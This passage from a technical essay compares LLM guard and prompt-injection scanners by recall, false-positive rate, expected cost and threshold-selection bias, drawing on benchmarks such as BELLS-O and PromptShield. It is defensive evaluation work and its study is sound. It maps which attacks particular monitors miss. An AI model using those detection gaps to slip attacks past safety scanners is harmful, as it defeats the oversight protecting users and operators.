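Neither study lets us compare scanners at the same false-positive rate. Qwen Guard catches 84.0% of unsafe texts at a false-positive rate of 46.0%, and GPT-OSS Safeguard catches 24.9% at 7.2%, but the results do not show which would catch more if both ran at 7.2%. The AUC column that Harsh and colleagues published does not show this either, because its values match those calculated from binary verdicts.

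Even when scanners are compared at the same false-positive rate, their ranking can depend on which rate is used, because their ROC curves can cross, as those of InjecGuard and PromptGuard do in the PromptShield results.

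## Choosing a metric from the cost of each error

F1, F2 and recall each weight missed attacks against false alarms, but none of these weightings is based on the application. A developer who can estimate the cost of each error can use those estimates to compare scanners instead.

### Expected cost per prompt

Let p be the base rate, R the recall, c_miss the average cost of a missed attack and c_alarm the average cost of a false alarm. The chance that a prompt is a missed attack is p(1 − R), and the chance that it is a false alarm is (1 − p)FPR. The expected cost of errors per prompt is therefore

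expected cost = p(1 − R) × c_miss + (1 − p)FPR × c_alarm

Suppose scanner A has higher recall than scanner B but also a higher false-positive rate. Switching from B to A saves p × (gain in recall) × c_miss and adds (1 − p) × (rise in FPR) × c_alarm. A is the cheaper scanner if

gain in recall / rise in FPR > ((1 − p) / p) × (c_alarm / c_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a team can decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack without estimating either cost in money.

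In the first test by Palit and Woods, the GPT-3.5 baseline had 93.9% recall and a 43.8% false-positive rate, against 50.1% and 5.7% for Lakera Guard. The baseline's recall is 0.438 higher and its false-positive rate is 0.381 higher, a ratio of 1.15. If 1% of prompts are attacks, there are 99 benign prompts per attack, so the baseline is the better choice only if a missed attack is more than 99 / 1.15, or about 86, times as harmful as a false alarm. In 100,000 prompts, it would catch 438 more attacks than Lakera Guard and wrongly flag about 37,700 more benign prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, the break-even ratio of harms is about 870. On the benchmark, where three-quarters of the prompts are attacks, it is 0.28, so the baseline can be the better choice even if a missed attack is less harmful than a false alarm.

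Comparing all the scanners in that test in the same way gives the cheapest one for each cost ratio, again at a base rate of 1%:

| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Cheapest choice (calculated) |
|---|---|
| below 15 | LangKit canary |
| 15 to 63 | Lakera Guard |
| 63 to 93 | LLM Guard |
| 93 to 912 | GPT-3.5 baseline |
| above 912 | Flag everything |

The last row amounts to switching the application off. The first row depends on the canary scanner's record of no false alarms, which comes from a test on only 121 benign prompts.

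The same reasoning sets the threshold of a single scanner. If its scores are calibrated, flagging a prompt with a chance q of being an attack is worthwhile when q × c_miss exceeds (1 − q) × c_alarm, which means

q > c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss)

If a missed attack is as bad as 99 false alarms, the scanner should flag any input with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

The average cost of a miss has to include attacks that the model would have refused anyway, which do little harm. A scanner with high recall on a benchmark may prevent little harm if it mostly catches these attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) therefore measures recall on 105 harmful requests that the protected model answered. An existing guard caught none of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 68% at 10%. Two fine-tuned versions caught 47% and 60% at the 0.1% rate.

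*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts delay together with false positives as "usability loss". But the scanner delays every prompt that waits for it, not only the ones it wrongly flags, so delay and running costs belong in the formula as a fixed amount per prompt.

### Why no β matches a cost ratio

On an ROC chart, operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, and the lines for different expected costs are parallel. Lines of equal F-beta differ in slope from one another, so a given β can match the cost ratio along only one of them.

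Rearranging the formula for F-beta's exchange rate gives the β at which one missed attack counts as c false alarms for a scanner with a score of F:

β² = F(1 + c) − 1

Suppose that 1% of prompts are attacks and a missed attack costs as much as 20 false alarms. The β that matches this cost ratio is 4.0 for a scanner with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, but about 2.2 for one with 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. A developer would have to use the same β for both scanners to compare them by F-beta, but can compare their expected costs without choosing a β.

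### Ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. That is plausible for threats and encouragement of self-harm, but the choice of metric also depends on how much worse a miss is.

Qwen Guard, the top model in the benchmark, has 6.7 points more recall than Nemotron Safety and a false-positive rate about 14.8 points higher. More than half the benchmark's texts are unsafe, and on that mix Qwen Guard is the better choice if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of texts were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. Someone could therefore prefer Qwen Guard on the benchmark and Nemotron Safety at the 1% base rate without changing their view of how bad each error is.

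Recall makes sense as the main metric when false alarms do very little harm, or when every candidate already has an acceptable false-positive rate. Otherwise, ranking by recall does not penalise a scanner that flags everything.

### Setting a false-positive budget first

A classifier that picks the more probable label treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues consider this wrong for prompt injection because nearly all inputs are benign. They therefore compare detectors by recall at a low, fixed false-positive rate.

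They want an especially low false-positive rate for a detector that a model provider runs on all its traffic, because that traffic includes ordinary chatbot conversations, where flagging an input brings almost no benefit. Detection is easier inside a single application, where the detector processes only that application's prompts.

The security company Lakera says in its evaluation guide that a successful trial typically has a false-positive rate of about 0.1% on the customer's own production data. The product has four sensitivity levels, and Lakera recommends starting with a lenient one and adjusting it to the customer's risk tolerance. Lakera has a commercial interest in avoiding complaints about blocked prompts, but its advice to measure on production data is sound.

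A scanner can meet a false-positive budget and still miss many harmful inputs. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, four dedicated guards all had lower false-positive rates than the average general-purpose model, yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. One general-purpose model with few false positives also let through a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

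The break-even formula shows what a budget costs. The larger PromptShield detector catches 65.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 94.8% at 1%. The extra 29.5 points of recall cost 0.9 points of false-positive rate, a ratio of about 33. Choosing the stricter threshold therefore implies a limit on how bad a miss is:

| Base rate | The 0.1% budget is cheaper than 1% if a miss costs less than |
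|---|---|
| 1% | 3 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 31 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 305 false alarms |

A false-positive budget of 0.1% is easy to defend if one input in 10,000 is an attack, but hard to defend if one in 100 is. Jacob and colleagues would probably agree, since they argue from the base rate. A developer who copies the number without knowing the base rate would miss that the right budget depends on it.

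### Averaging F1 over datasets

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses average F1 as the headline metric in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* because a model scores well on it only by catching unsafe content without raising too many false alarms. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models took part, and says it did the analysis independently. GuardBench, a benchmark built from 40 safety datasets, also reports F1.

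The comparison covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

- WildGuardTest supplies 1,699 synthetic and human-written prompts.
- ToxicChat supplies 5,083 prompts from real users of a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.
- XSTest supplies 450 prompts written to detect excessive refusals. Of these, 250 are safe but contain words common in unsafe requests, and 200 are unsafe.

Each dataset counts for a third of the average, so that ToxicChat does not dominate the result. Equal weighting corrects for differences in the number of prompts but not in the base rates. The example scanner from earlier sections, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would therefore have an F1 of about 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest.

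The average also obscures the false positives that XSTest is meant to reveal. If that scanner wrongly flagged 25% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 5%, its F1 on XSTest would fall to 0.76, but its average over the three datasets would fall by only 0.034. A competing scanner could make up that difference with slightly better recall on the other two datasets.

Artificial Analysis seems aware of the problem, because it also charts recall against specificity, which is 1 − FPR. It recommends prioritizing specificity for social platforms, consumer chatbots and creative tools, and recall for clinical tools and child-safety systems. For the second group, it says recall on the relevant harms matters more than aggregate F1. This is good advice, and it means the headline number is useful mainly for narrowing the list of candidates.

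### Reporting the rates separately: BELLS and BELLS-O

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, has published two benchmarks that show detection and false alarms in separate columns. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) uses the first, BELLS, to compare five specialised products with general-purpose models that simply classified prompts as harmful or benign.

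BELLS also has a combined score:

BELLS score = ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct harmful requests + ½ × (1 − FPR)

The jailbreak recall is a weighted average. Narrative jailbreaks, such as role play, make up 85% of the jailbreak prompts and get about 70% of the weight. Simple text transformations get 19%, and attacks that another model refined get 11%, although there are only 60 of them. The false-positive rate is calculated on direct benign prompts. The score leaves out borderline prompts and benign requests in jailbreak form because the right answer for those is unclear.

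Mariaccia and colleagues give the false-positive rate half of the total weight so that a program that flags everything doesn't score well. Such a program would score about 0.67 if the three weights were equal. With the chosen weights, it scores 0.5, the same as a program that flags nothing.

The score trades average recall against the false-positive rate just as informedness does, so at a base rate of 1% it too counts a missed attack as 99 false alarms. This may suit Mariaccia and colleagues, who argue that misses are the bigger danger in high-stakes settings, but it is not obvious from the formula, which seems to emphasize false alarms by giving them half the weight.

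GPT-4 scored highest at 0.926, though it had also helped label the data. LLM Guard scored 0.700. It raised no false alarms and caught about 80% of one class of attacks but only 0.2% of the other. The main results table lists the 80% as recall on direct requests, but a breakdown by type of harm shows that LLM Guard caught almost none of them, so the table's two recall columns are probably swapped. A swap would not change the score, because both columns have equal weight, but a developer choosing a scanner would need the separate rates to know which attacks it misses.

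The second benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), also measures delay and price. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, up from 28 in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It doesn't use a composite score because that would hide which scanner suits a given limit on delay.

For input moderation, the benchmark has 1,100 harmful prompts, divided equally among 11 categories, and 300 benign ones. The jailbreak test includes 6,406 prompts made by applying 13 techniques to 720 ordinary requests, along with three other collections. Two public datasets test prompt injection. These are some of the results:

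| Task and system | Recall | FPR | Delay | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moderation: Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Input moderation: gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Jailbreaks: Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
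| Prompt injection: Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Prompt injection: PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection: gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

The best specialised guards match the best general-purpose models on input moderation and are typically about five times faster. General-purpose models do better on jailbreaks because the dedicated detectors tend to flag any prompt written like a jailbreak. Two dedicated detectors lead on prompt injection, although the general-purpose models were told to look for harm and might do better if asked about injections. Newer and larger models in the same family mostly improve by raising fewer false alarms rather than by catching more attacks.

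Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate should not be read as the share of ordinary users it would block. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request, such as a cooking question, benign even when it is wrapped in a jailbreak template with elaborate role play. Few ordinary users write such prompts, though some fiction writers might. They also tested the default configuration, and Lakera's guide advises against evaluating with the default policy because it is the strictest.

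On prompt injection, Lakera Guard's recall is 3.5 points higher than PIGuard's, but its false-positive rate is 14.1 points higher. By the break-even formula, at a base rate of 1%, Lakera Guard is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 400 times as much as a false alarm. A ranking by recall would put it first whatever the relative cost of these errors.

With separate columns, readers still have to weigh the results themselves, and many want a ranking. CeSIA's online *BELLS-O* leaderboard provides one. By default, it gives equal weight to detection, false-positive rate, delay and price, according to the project's documentation. Users can change the weights, but the default ranking has the same weakness as any other composite score.

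### What a flag triggers

The cost ratio depends on what the application does with a flagged prompt. In the break-even formula, c_miss should include only the harm that a flag would prevent, and c_alarm should include all the consequences of a wrong flag.

Blocking a prompt prevents all the harm it would have caused, but a false alarm denies a user an answer or can end an agent's task. Liu found that Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, which would stop 3.1% of tasks. The harm there is the lost task, so a second false alarm in the same task adds none.

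With **human review**, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but correct flags take time too, so the size of the team can matter more than the cost ratio. If the scanner checks 100,000 prompts a day and analysts can read 300 flagged ones, the false-positive rate has to stay below 0.3%, and the useful metric is recall at that rate. Review also prevents less harm if the model has already answered by the time an analyst reads the prompt.

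A second, slower check makes the first scanner's false alarms much less harmful. Suppose the second check confirms 97% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The whole system would have 92.7% recall and a 0.29% false-positive rate with Lakera Guard as the first scanner, or 89.3% recall and a 0.006% false-positive rate with PIGuard. At a base rate of 1%, the two systems break even when one missed attack is as harmful as about 8 wrongly blocked prompts, compared with about 400 without the second check.

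Lakera Guard would send about 140 more prompts per 1,000 to the second check. At GPT-5.2's price in BELLS-O, that would add about 15 cents and make those users wait about another second. But PIGuard alone has 92.1% recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate, almost the same as the two-step system with Lakera Guard. The second check would have to miss fewer than 3% of attacks to be worth much.

**Logging** alone stops no attacks, but its false alarms do almost no harm. The logs are useful for later investigation, such as finding accounts that keep sending attacks. An application that only logs can store the scanner's score and choose a threshold later. Logging is also an easy way to measure the false-positive rate on real traffic before blocking anyone.

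A scanner's error rates also change between applications. Gakh and Bahsi recommend Vigil where false positives are critical and Rebuff everywhere else, because in their tests Rebuff caught many more attacks with only a tiny increase in false positives. But Palit and Woods measured Rebuff's false-positive rate at 68%. Gakh and Bahsi are right to choose by application, but Rebuff would have been a poor choice for anyone whose traffic resembled Palit and Woods's test.

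PIGuard also has a much higher false-positive rate when used with agents. The rate was 0.3% on the prompt-injection datasets in BELLS-O, but Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of tasks. Protect AI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails and 66.9% of the outputs from τ-bench. Estimating the cost of each error can't correct for a false-positive rate measured on text unlike what the scanner will process in use.

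### A choice for two applications

For example, two applications might both read outside text, with one input in 1,000 containing an injection. The first summarises web pages and blocks any page the scanner flags. A missed injection usually spoils one summary, which the developer considers as bad as 10 wrongly blocked pages. The second reads suppliers' emails and can pay invoices. It sends flagged emails to a clerk, who needs a minute to review each one. A missed injection could send money to a criminal, so the developer considers a miss as bad as 1,000 unnecessary reviews.

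Both developers are considering the larger PromptShield detector at the four false-positive rates for which Jacob and colleagues report recall. The costs below are for 100,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks. One unit is the cost of a single false alarm in each developer's own application.

| FPR | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost for the summariser | Cost for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
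| No scanner | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% | 50 | 52.5 | 575 | 52,520 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 34.7 | 447 | 34,770 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 12.2 | 622 | 12,700 |
| 1% | 999 | 5.2 | 1,051 | 6,199 |

The summariser should use the threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate. At 1%, the scanner catches nearly every attack, but the application is still worse off than it would be without a scanner. The summariser's developer should compare other scanners by their recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

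The invoice assistant should use the 1% threshold, which gives the clerk about 1,100 emails to read. A higher false-positive rate would be worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point caught at least one more attack. The assistant's developer should compare scanners by recall at the highest false-positive rate the clerk can handle.

With a fixed metric, both developers would choose the same operating point. F1 and F2 are both highest at the 0.1% rate, where errors would cost the invoice assistant more than five times as much as at its best option. Recall minus the false-positive rate, which ranks operating points in the same order as the BELLS score, is highest at 1%, the worst option for the summariser.

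The estimates of how much harm each error does can be rough. At this base rate, the 0.1% threshold is the best of the four if a miss does as much harm as 3 to 18 false alarms, the 0.5% threshold is best from 18 to 71, and the 1% threshold is best above that. The invoice assistant's developer could be wrong about this ratio by a factor of ten and still choose the right threshold.

An error in the base rate matters just as much. If only one input in 10,000 were an attack, each of those limits would be about ten times higher. The invoice assistant should still use the 1% threshold, but the summariser would do slightly better with no scanner than with any of the four.

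## Choosing the threshold on the test set

The two developers in the last section chose between thresholds that Jacob and colleagues had set on PromptShield's evaluation data. The published results show that some threshold gives the larger detector a 0.1% false-positive rate on those prompts, but the summariser's developer needs one that will give 0.1% on web pages nobody has collected yet. A threshold chosen on a test set usually performs better there than on new text, partly by luck and partly because it suits the kind of prompts in that set.

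### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

The result measured at any threshold is the true performance plus or minus some luck. A tester who tries every threshold on the test set and keeps the best one selects for luck as well as quality, and the luck does not carry over to new data.

In the ten invented prompts used earlier to draw an ROC curve, changing one score is enough to remove the best threshold's lead. Recall minus the false-positive rate was highest, at 0.6, with the threshold just below 0.55. If the benign prompt that scored 0.40 had scored 0.60 instead, that threshold would give only 0.4, the same as thresholds just below 0.91, 0.74 and 0.20.

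Medical researchers have measured this effect in diagnostic tests, many of which produce a number that doctors need a cut-off to interpret. A common choice is the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated studies that chose a cut-off this way and reported accuracy on the same patients. When the true sensitivity (recall) and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 people reported about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people reported 86%. The shape of the score distribution made little difference.

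Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in that population was a score of 8, with a recall of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose a cut-off for each sample using that sample's data.

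| People per sample | Average error in recall, cut-off chosen on the sample | Average error in recall, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Some of the overstatement comes from samples where the chosen cut-off was lower, which actually catches more cases. But recall was also overstated, on average, in samples where the chosen cut-off was 8.

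Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value. Only a tenth of the participants had depression, so a sample of 100 had about ten cases, and a few unusual scores among them could change the measured recall a lot. Scanner benchmarks often have fewer benign prompts than attacks, which makes the false-positive rate less reliable than recall.

### The bias in a measured false-positive rate

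For the false-positive rate, the size of the bias follows from a short counting argument. Suppose a test has n benign prompts, no two scores tie, and future benign prompts come from the same source. The tester sorts the benign scores from highest to lowest and flags only prompts that score above the j-th highest. The j − 1 benign prompts above that score are false alarms, so

measured FPR = (j − 1) / n

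Now a new benign prompt arrives. The n existing scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, counting the space above the highest score and the space below the lowest. Because the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, and so to fall in any of the gaps. Exactly j of the gaps are above the j-th highest score, which gives

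expected true FPR = j / (n + 1)

This holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

| Benign test prompts | Expected true FPR when the test measured 0% | Expected true FPR when the test measured 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The difference arises because new benign prompts can score in the gap just above the threshold, where no benign test prompt did. A tester could avoid the bias by raising the threshold to the top of that gap, just below the lowest-scoring false alarm, but would then miss any attacks that score inside it. A tester who wants the most recall for a given false-positive rate sets the threshold at the bottom of the gap instead.

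These are averages, and a single test can be off by much more. If a tester flags only prompts that score higher than all 100 benign prompts in the test set, the true false-positive rate still has a 37% chance of being above 1% and about a 5% chance of being above 3%.

The measured recall is a fair estimate if the threshold was chosen using only the benign prompts. If a scanner at such a threshold catches 95% of attacks with no false alarms among 100 benign prompts, the 95% is a fair estimate of its recall there, but its false-positive rate should be estimated at about 1%, not 0%. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 or minimise expected cost depends on both the attacks and the benign prompts, so chance can make both measured rates look better than they are.

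### What a larger test set cannot fix

With a million benign prompts from one benchmark, the bias from luck would be negligible, but the threshold would still be fitted to that benchmark's prompts and might not suit an application's. In the PromptShield experiment, for example, more application prompts would not have stopped the false-positive rate rising from 1% to 1.61% on chatbot prompts.

The mismatch can be far worse. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained detectors of AI-written text, some with the standard objective and others with one that rewards high recall at low false-positive rates. This task differs from input scanning but uses the same metrics. On the project's own test set, every detector had an average AUC above 0.99.

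They then tested the detectors in a mock deployment on student essays from other collections, 3,958 human and 5,120 AI-generated. The lowest false-positive rate was 91.4% among the detectors with standard training and 0.66% among the others, with recall of about 85% in both cases. A difference that large across thousands of essays cannot be due to chance. The detector with the 91.4% rate flagged human essays more often than AI-generated ones, so a new threshold alone would not have fixed it.

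### Reading recall off the test curve

Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds behind PromptShield's headline figures on the evaluation data, searching for a separate threshold for each target false-positive rate. They did the same for every rival detector. They acknowledge that people who run a detector will not necessarily have test data, write that they should have used their validation split, and recommend that others use one.

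Luck probably improved the results very little. If about half of the 24,000 evaluation prompts are benign, a measured false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to an expected true rate of 1.01%, and a measured 0.05% corresponds to 0.058%. The comparison between detectors is also fair, because all their thresholds were chosen the same way.

Choosing the threshold on the validation split would also have had problems. The split has about 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from training data that is about half benign. With roughly 500 benign prompts, one false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, so the split is too small to locate a threshold for 0.1% or 0.05%. It also comes from the training sources, which Jacob and colleagues describe as simpler than the evaluation sources. A threshold set there might well have raised more false alarms than intended on the evaluation data. That would have made the detector look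 worse, but the result would have been useful because developers who deploy the detector also have to set its threshold on data that may differ from the prompts it will scan.

Recall read off a test curve, like AUC, is a fair summary of a scanner's scores. It shows how well the scanner separates the test set's attacks from its benign prompts in the part of the curve that matters. To use recall this way, the tester should treat every scanner alike, use enough benign prompts and state where the threshold came from.

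The same number misleads customers when a vendor presents it as "catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms". A customer can get that result only by finding the right threshold without the test set. On PromptShield, PromptGuard needed a threshold of 0.99988, which few customers would have guessed.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses both approaches. For each model, the researchers tried a range of thresholds on a validation set and kept the one with the highest macro-F1, here the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts. They then applied that threshold unchanged to a test set from the same sources and to three sets from other sources. A developer could therefore have achieved the macro-F1 results with the information available beforehand.

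The paper also reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which the researchers read from each test set's own ROC curve. A single row of results can therefore combine four thresholds, the frozen one used for macro-F1 and three for recall that nobody could have known in advance. No single threshold gives all the results in such a row, so it does not describe one operating point.

The validation set was too small to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. It has 108 attacks but only 41 benign prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.4%. Even a threshold at the highest benign score has an expected false-positive rate of 1/42 on new benign prompts, also 2.4%. The matching test set has 40 benign prompts, so its ROC curve has points at 0% and 2.5% but none in between. Repeating the work with three random splits shows how much the results vary, but each split had the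 same small number of benign prompts.

### Tuning one scanner and not its rivals

A default threshold can make a good scanner look bad, as it did for Prompt Guard 2 in the comparison with PIGuard. A researcher who tuned a new scanner's threshold on the test set but left Prompt Guard 2 at its default would report a large improvement, much of it due to the tuning.

Default thresholds are right for measuring how well a scanner works for a buyer who doesn't adjust it. The new scanner then also needs a default threshold, fixed before the test.

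Comparison is harder when the rivals' results come from published papers and the tester cannot change the rivals' thresholds. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, instead adjusts Gate's threshold for each dataset until its false-positive rate equals the competitor's published rate, and then compares F1.

Matching the rates is sensible, but only Lakera Guard's threshold was fixed before the test. Its false-positive rate on the Deepset dataset was 0.7%, or about three of the 399 benign prompts, which is therefore an unbiased estimate for prompts of that kind. Goehausen and Sousa chose Gate's threshold to match that rate on the same dataset. By the formula above, a threshold with three false alarms out of 399 has an expected true rate of up to 4/400, or 1.0%.

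That bias is too small to explain the difference in F1 between Gate (88.7%) and Lakera Guard (82.3%). Gate probably benefited more from having trained on other prompts from the same dataset. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the test set, which they call "double-dipping", slightly overstates their F1. For some of their confidence intervals, they account for this by choosing the threshold again in every random resample of the data.

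The selection of results is harder to defend. Lakera Guard has its own comparison column. For all other competitors, the main table shows a matched result only if re-tuning improved Gate's F1, so readers don't see the datasets where re-tuning lowered it.

### A separate threshold for each dataset

Gate's headline results use one threshold for all 16 datasets, which is better practice than tuning one for each dataset. Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold using five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 prompts, scoring each fold with a model trained on the other four. They took the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

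The paper says in one place that the threshold was chosen by searching the same held-out scores that supply the results, and in another that it was chosen on separate slices of the training data. If the first account is correct, the reported false-positive rate of 1.0% is simply the limit imposed in that search. Even then, chance would have little effect on the rate, because the published rates imply roughly 3,200 benign prompts, and with that many the expected true rate is about 1.03%.

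Replacing the global threshold with a separate one for Gate's sample of BIPIA, matched to a false-positive rate of 0%, raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. If neither threshold produced false positives, recall rose from about 67% to 85%. But the sample has only 125 prompts. Even if all of them were benign, a threshold set at the highest benign score would be expected to flag 0.8% of new benign prompts from the same source. On ILION-Bench, a role-playing benchmark, re-tuning raised F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%, at a false-positive rate of 7.9%.

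An application with one threshold for all its text cannot have these results together. Suppose a scanner reads chat messages and documents, and documents tend to get higher scores even when they are harmless. These figures are invented:

| | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 90% recall, 1% FPR | 60% recall, 0.1% FPR |
| Documents | 95% recall, 12% FPR | 80% recall, 1% FPR |

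A benchmark that picks a separate threshold for each type of text would report an average recall of 85% at a 1% false-positive rate. A developer who had to choose one of these thresholds for both types, and wanted a false-positive rate of at most 1% on each, would use a threshold of 0.85 and get 70% recall.

Separate thresholds are legitimate if the application knows where each text came from. An email assistant, for example, can treat messages from its user differently from incoming mail. Its developer should choose each threshold on validation data from the same source and test both thresholds on new data.

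The best threshold can also differ between small datasets by chance. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cut-off other than the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population. But samples of 100 from a single population gave cut-offs from 2 to 21. A tester who finds different best thresholds on two small sets of prompts should suspect chance before concluding that the text is different.

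For each dataset, Goehausen and Sousa find the threshold that would give the target false-positive rate, and they report how widely these thresholds spread around the global one. More benchmarks should publish this spread, along with the number of benign prompts in each dataset, because a developer who sees a wide spread can tell that someone else's threshold is unlikely to work.

The thresholds that maximised F1 in Gate's five folds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. Goehausen and Sousa describe this as tight clustering, which overstates it, but F1 was between 98.48% and 98.68% in every fold. When F1 is nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, chance largely determines which one scores highest. The choice still affects false alarms. Across all the datasets, the false-positive rate was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.0% at the headline threshold, while F1 differed by only 1.3 points.

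### Split, choose, freeze, test once

This problem in security research predates LLM scanners. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One is biased parameter selection, in which a system's final settings depend indirectly on the test set. Their example is an intrusion detector whose threshold is chosen from the test set's ROC curve. Because real network traffic varies so much, an operator may be unable to reproduce that operating point.

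They recommend a separate validation set and consider strict separation enough to solve the problem for thresholds. Separation does remove the bias from picking a threshold that happens to suit the test set. But if the validation and test sets are random halves of one benchmark, a threshold can pass the test and still fail on a different kind of traffic, as in their own example. The benign validation prompts should therefore come from the application itself wherever possible.

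For a scanner, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Split.** Divide the labelled prompts into a validation set and a test set before scoring any of them. Keep near-copies together, such as attacks built from one template, or the test set will contain prompts that the validation set has already shown.
2. **Choose.** Write down the rule first, for example "the lowest threshold that meets our false-positive limit", and apply it to the validation set.
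3. **Freeze.** Record the threshold together with the model version and the way the code computes the score. A change to either one can move the operating point.
4. **Test once.** Run the frozen scanner on the test set and report the recall and false-positive rate that result, with the counts behind them.

If the target false-positive rate was 1% and the scanner's rate on the test set is 1.6%, the result to report is 1.6%. A developer can then raise the threshold, but doing so turns the test set into validation data, so the new threshold has to be tested on new prompts.

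Other choices, such as the wording of a judge's instructions or which of a model's output probabilities to use as the score, should also be made without the test set. Trying four prompts on the test set and publishing the best result is the same mistake as trying four thresholds.

Cross-validation can help teams that have too few prompts to split, provided they choose the threshold for each part using only the other parts. Leeflang and colleagues tried a version that leaves out one patient at a time, and methods that smooth the ROC curve or assume a particular distribution of scores. These methods reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong, and reliable estimates still needed large samples.

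### How many benign prompts a false-positive limit needs

If a developer chooses the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1% on a validation set, the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. A developer who has promised a limit needs more assurance. The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a limit on one error rate, here the false-positive rate, and then minimises the other, the false-negative rate. Because the developer has only a sample of benign prompts, in practice this means choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the true false-positive rate within the limit with high confidence, such as 95%.

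The most cautious threshold that the benign prompts themselves can supply is the highest benign score in the validation set. Call the limit α, and consider the most suspicious-looking share α of all benign prompts. The threshold breaks the limit only if none of the n validation prompts came from that share, and the chance of this is

P(true FPR > α) = (1 − α)ⁿ

For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α):

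| Limit on the FPR | Benign validation prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

With fewer prompts than this, no threshold taken from the benign scores can support the claim. The 41 benign validation prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* can support a limit no lower than about 7%. PromptShield's roughly 500 prompts are enough for a 1% limit but not for a 0.5% limit.

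The minimum number is expensive in recall. A threshold at the highest of 299 benign scores has an expected true false-positive rate of only 1/300, or 0.33%, so the scanner misses attacks that it could have caught within the 1% limit. With more benign prompts, the developer can allow some false alarms in validation and keep the same confidence:

| Benign validation prompts | False alarms allowed for a 1% limit | Measured FPR | Expected true FPR |
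|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | 0.84% |

The larger PromptShield detector's recall was seven points higher at a false-positive rate of 1% than at 0.5%. Benign prompts are usually the easiest data for an application to collect, so a team that wants more recall may do better to collect several thousand of them than to look for another scanner.

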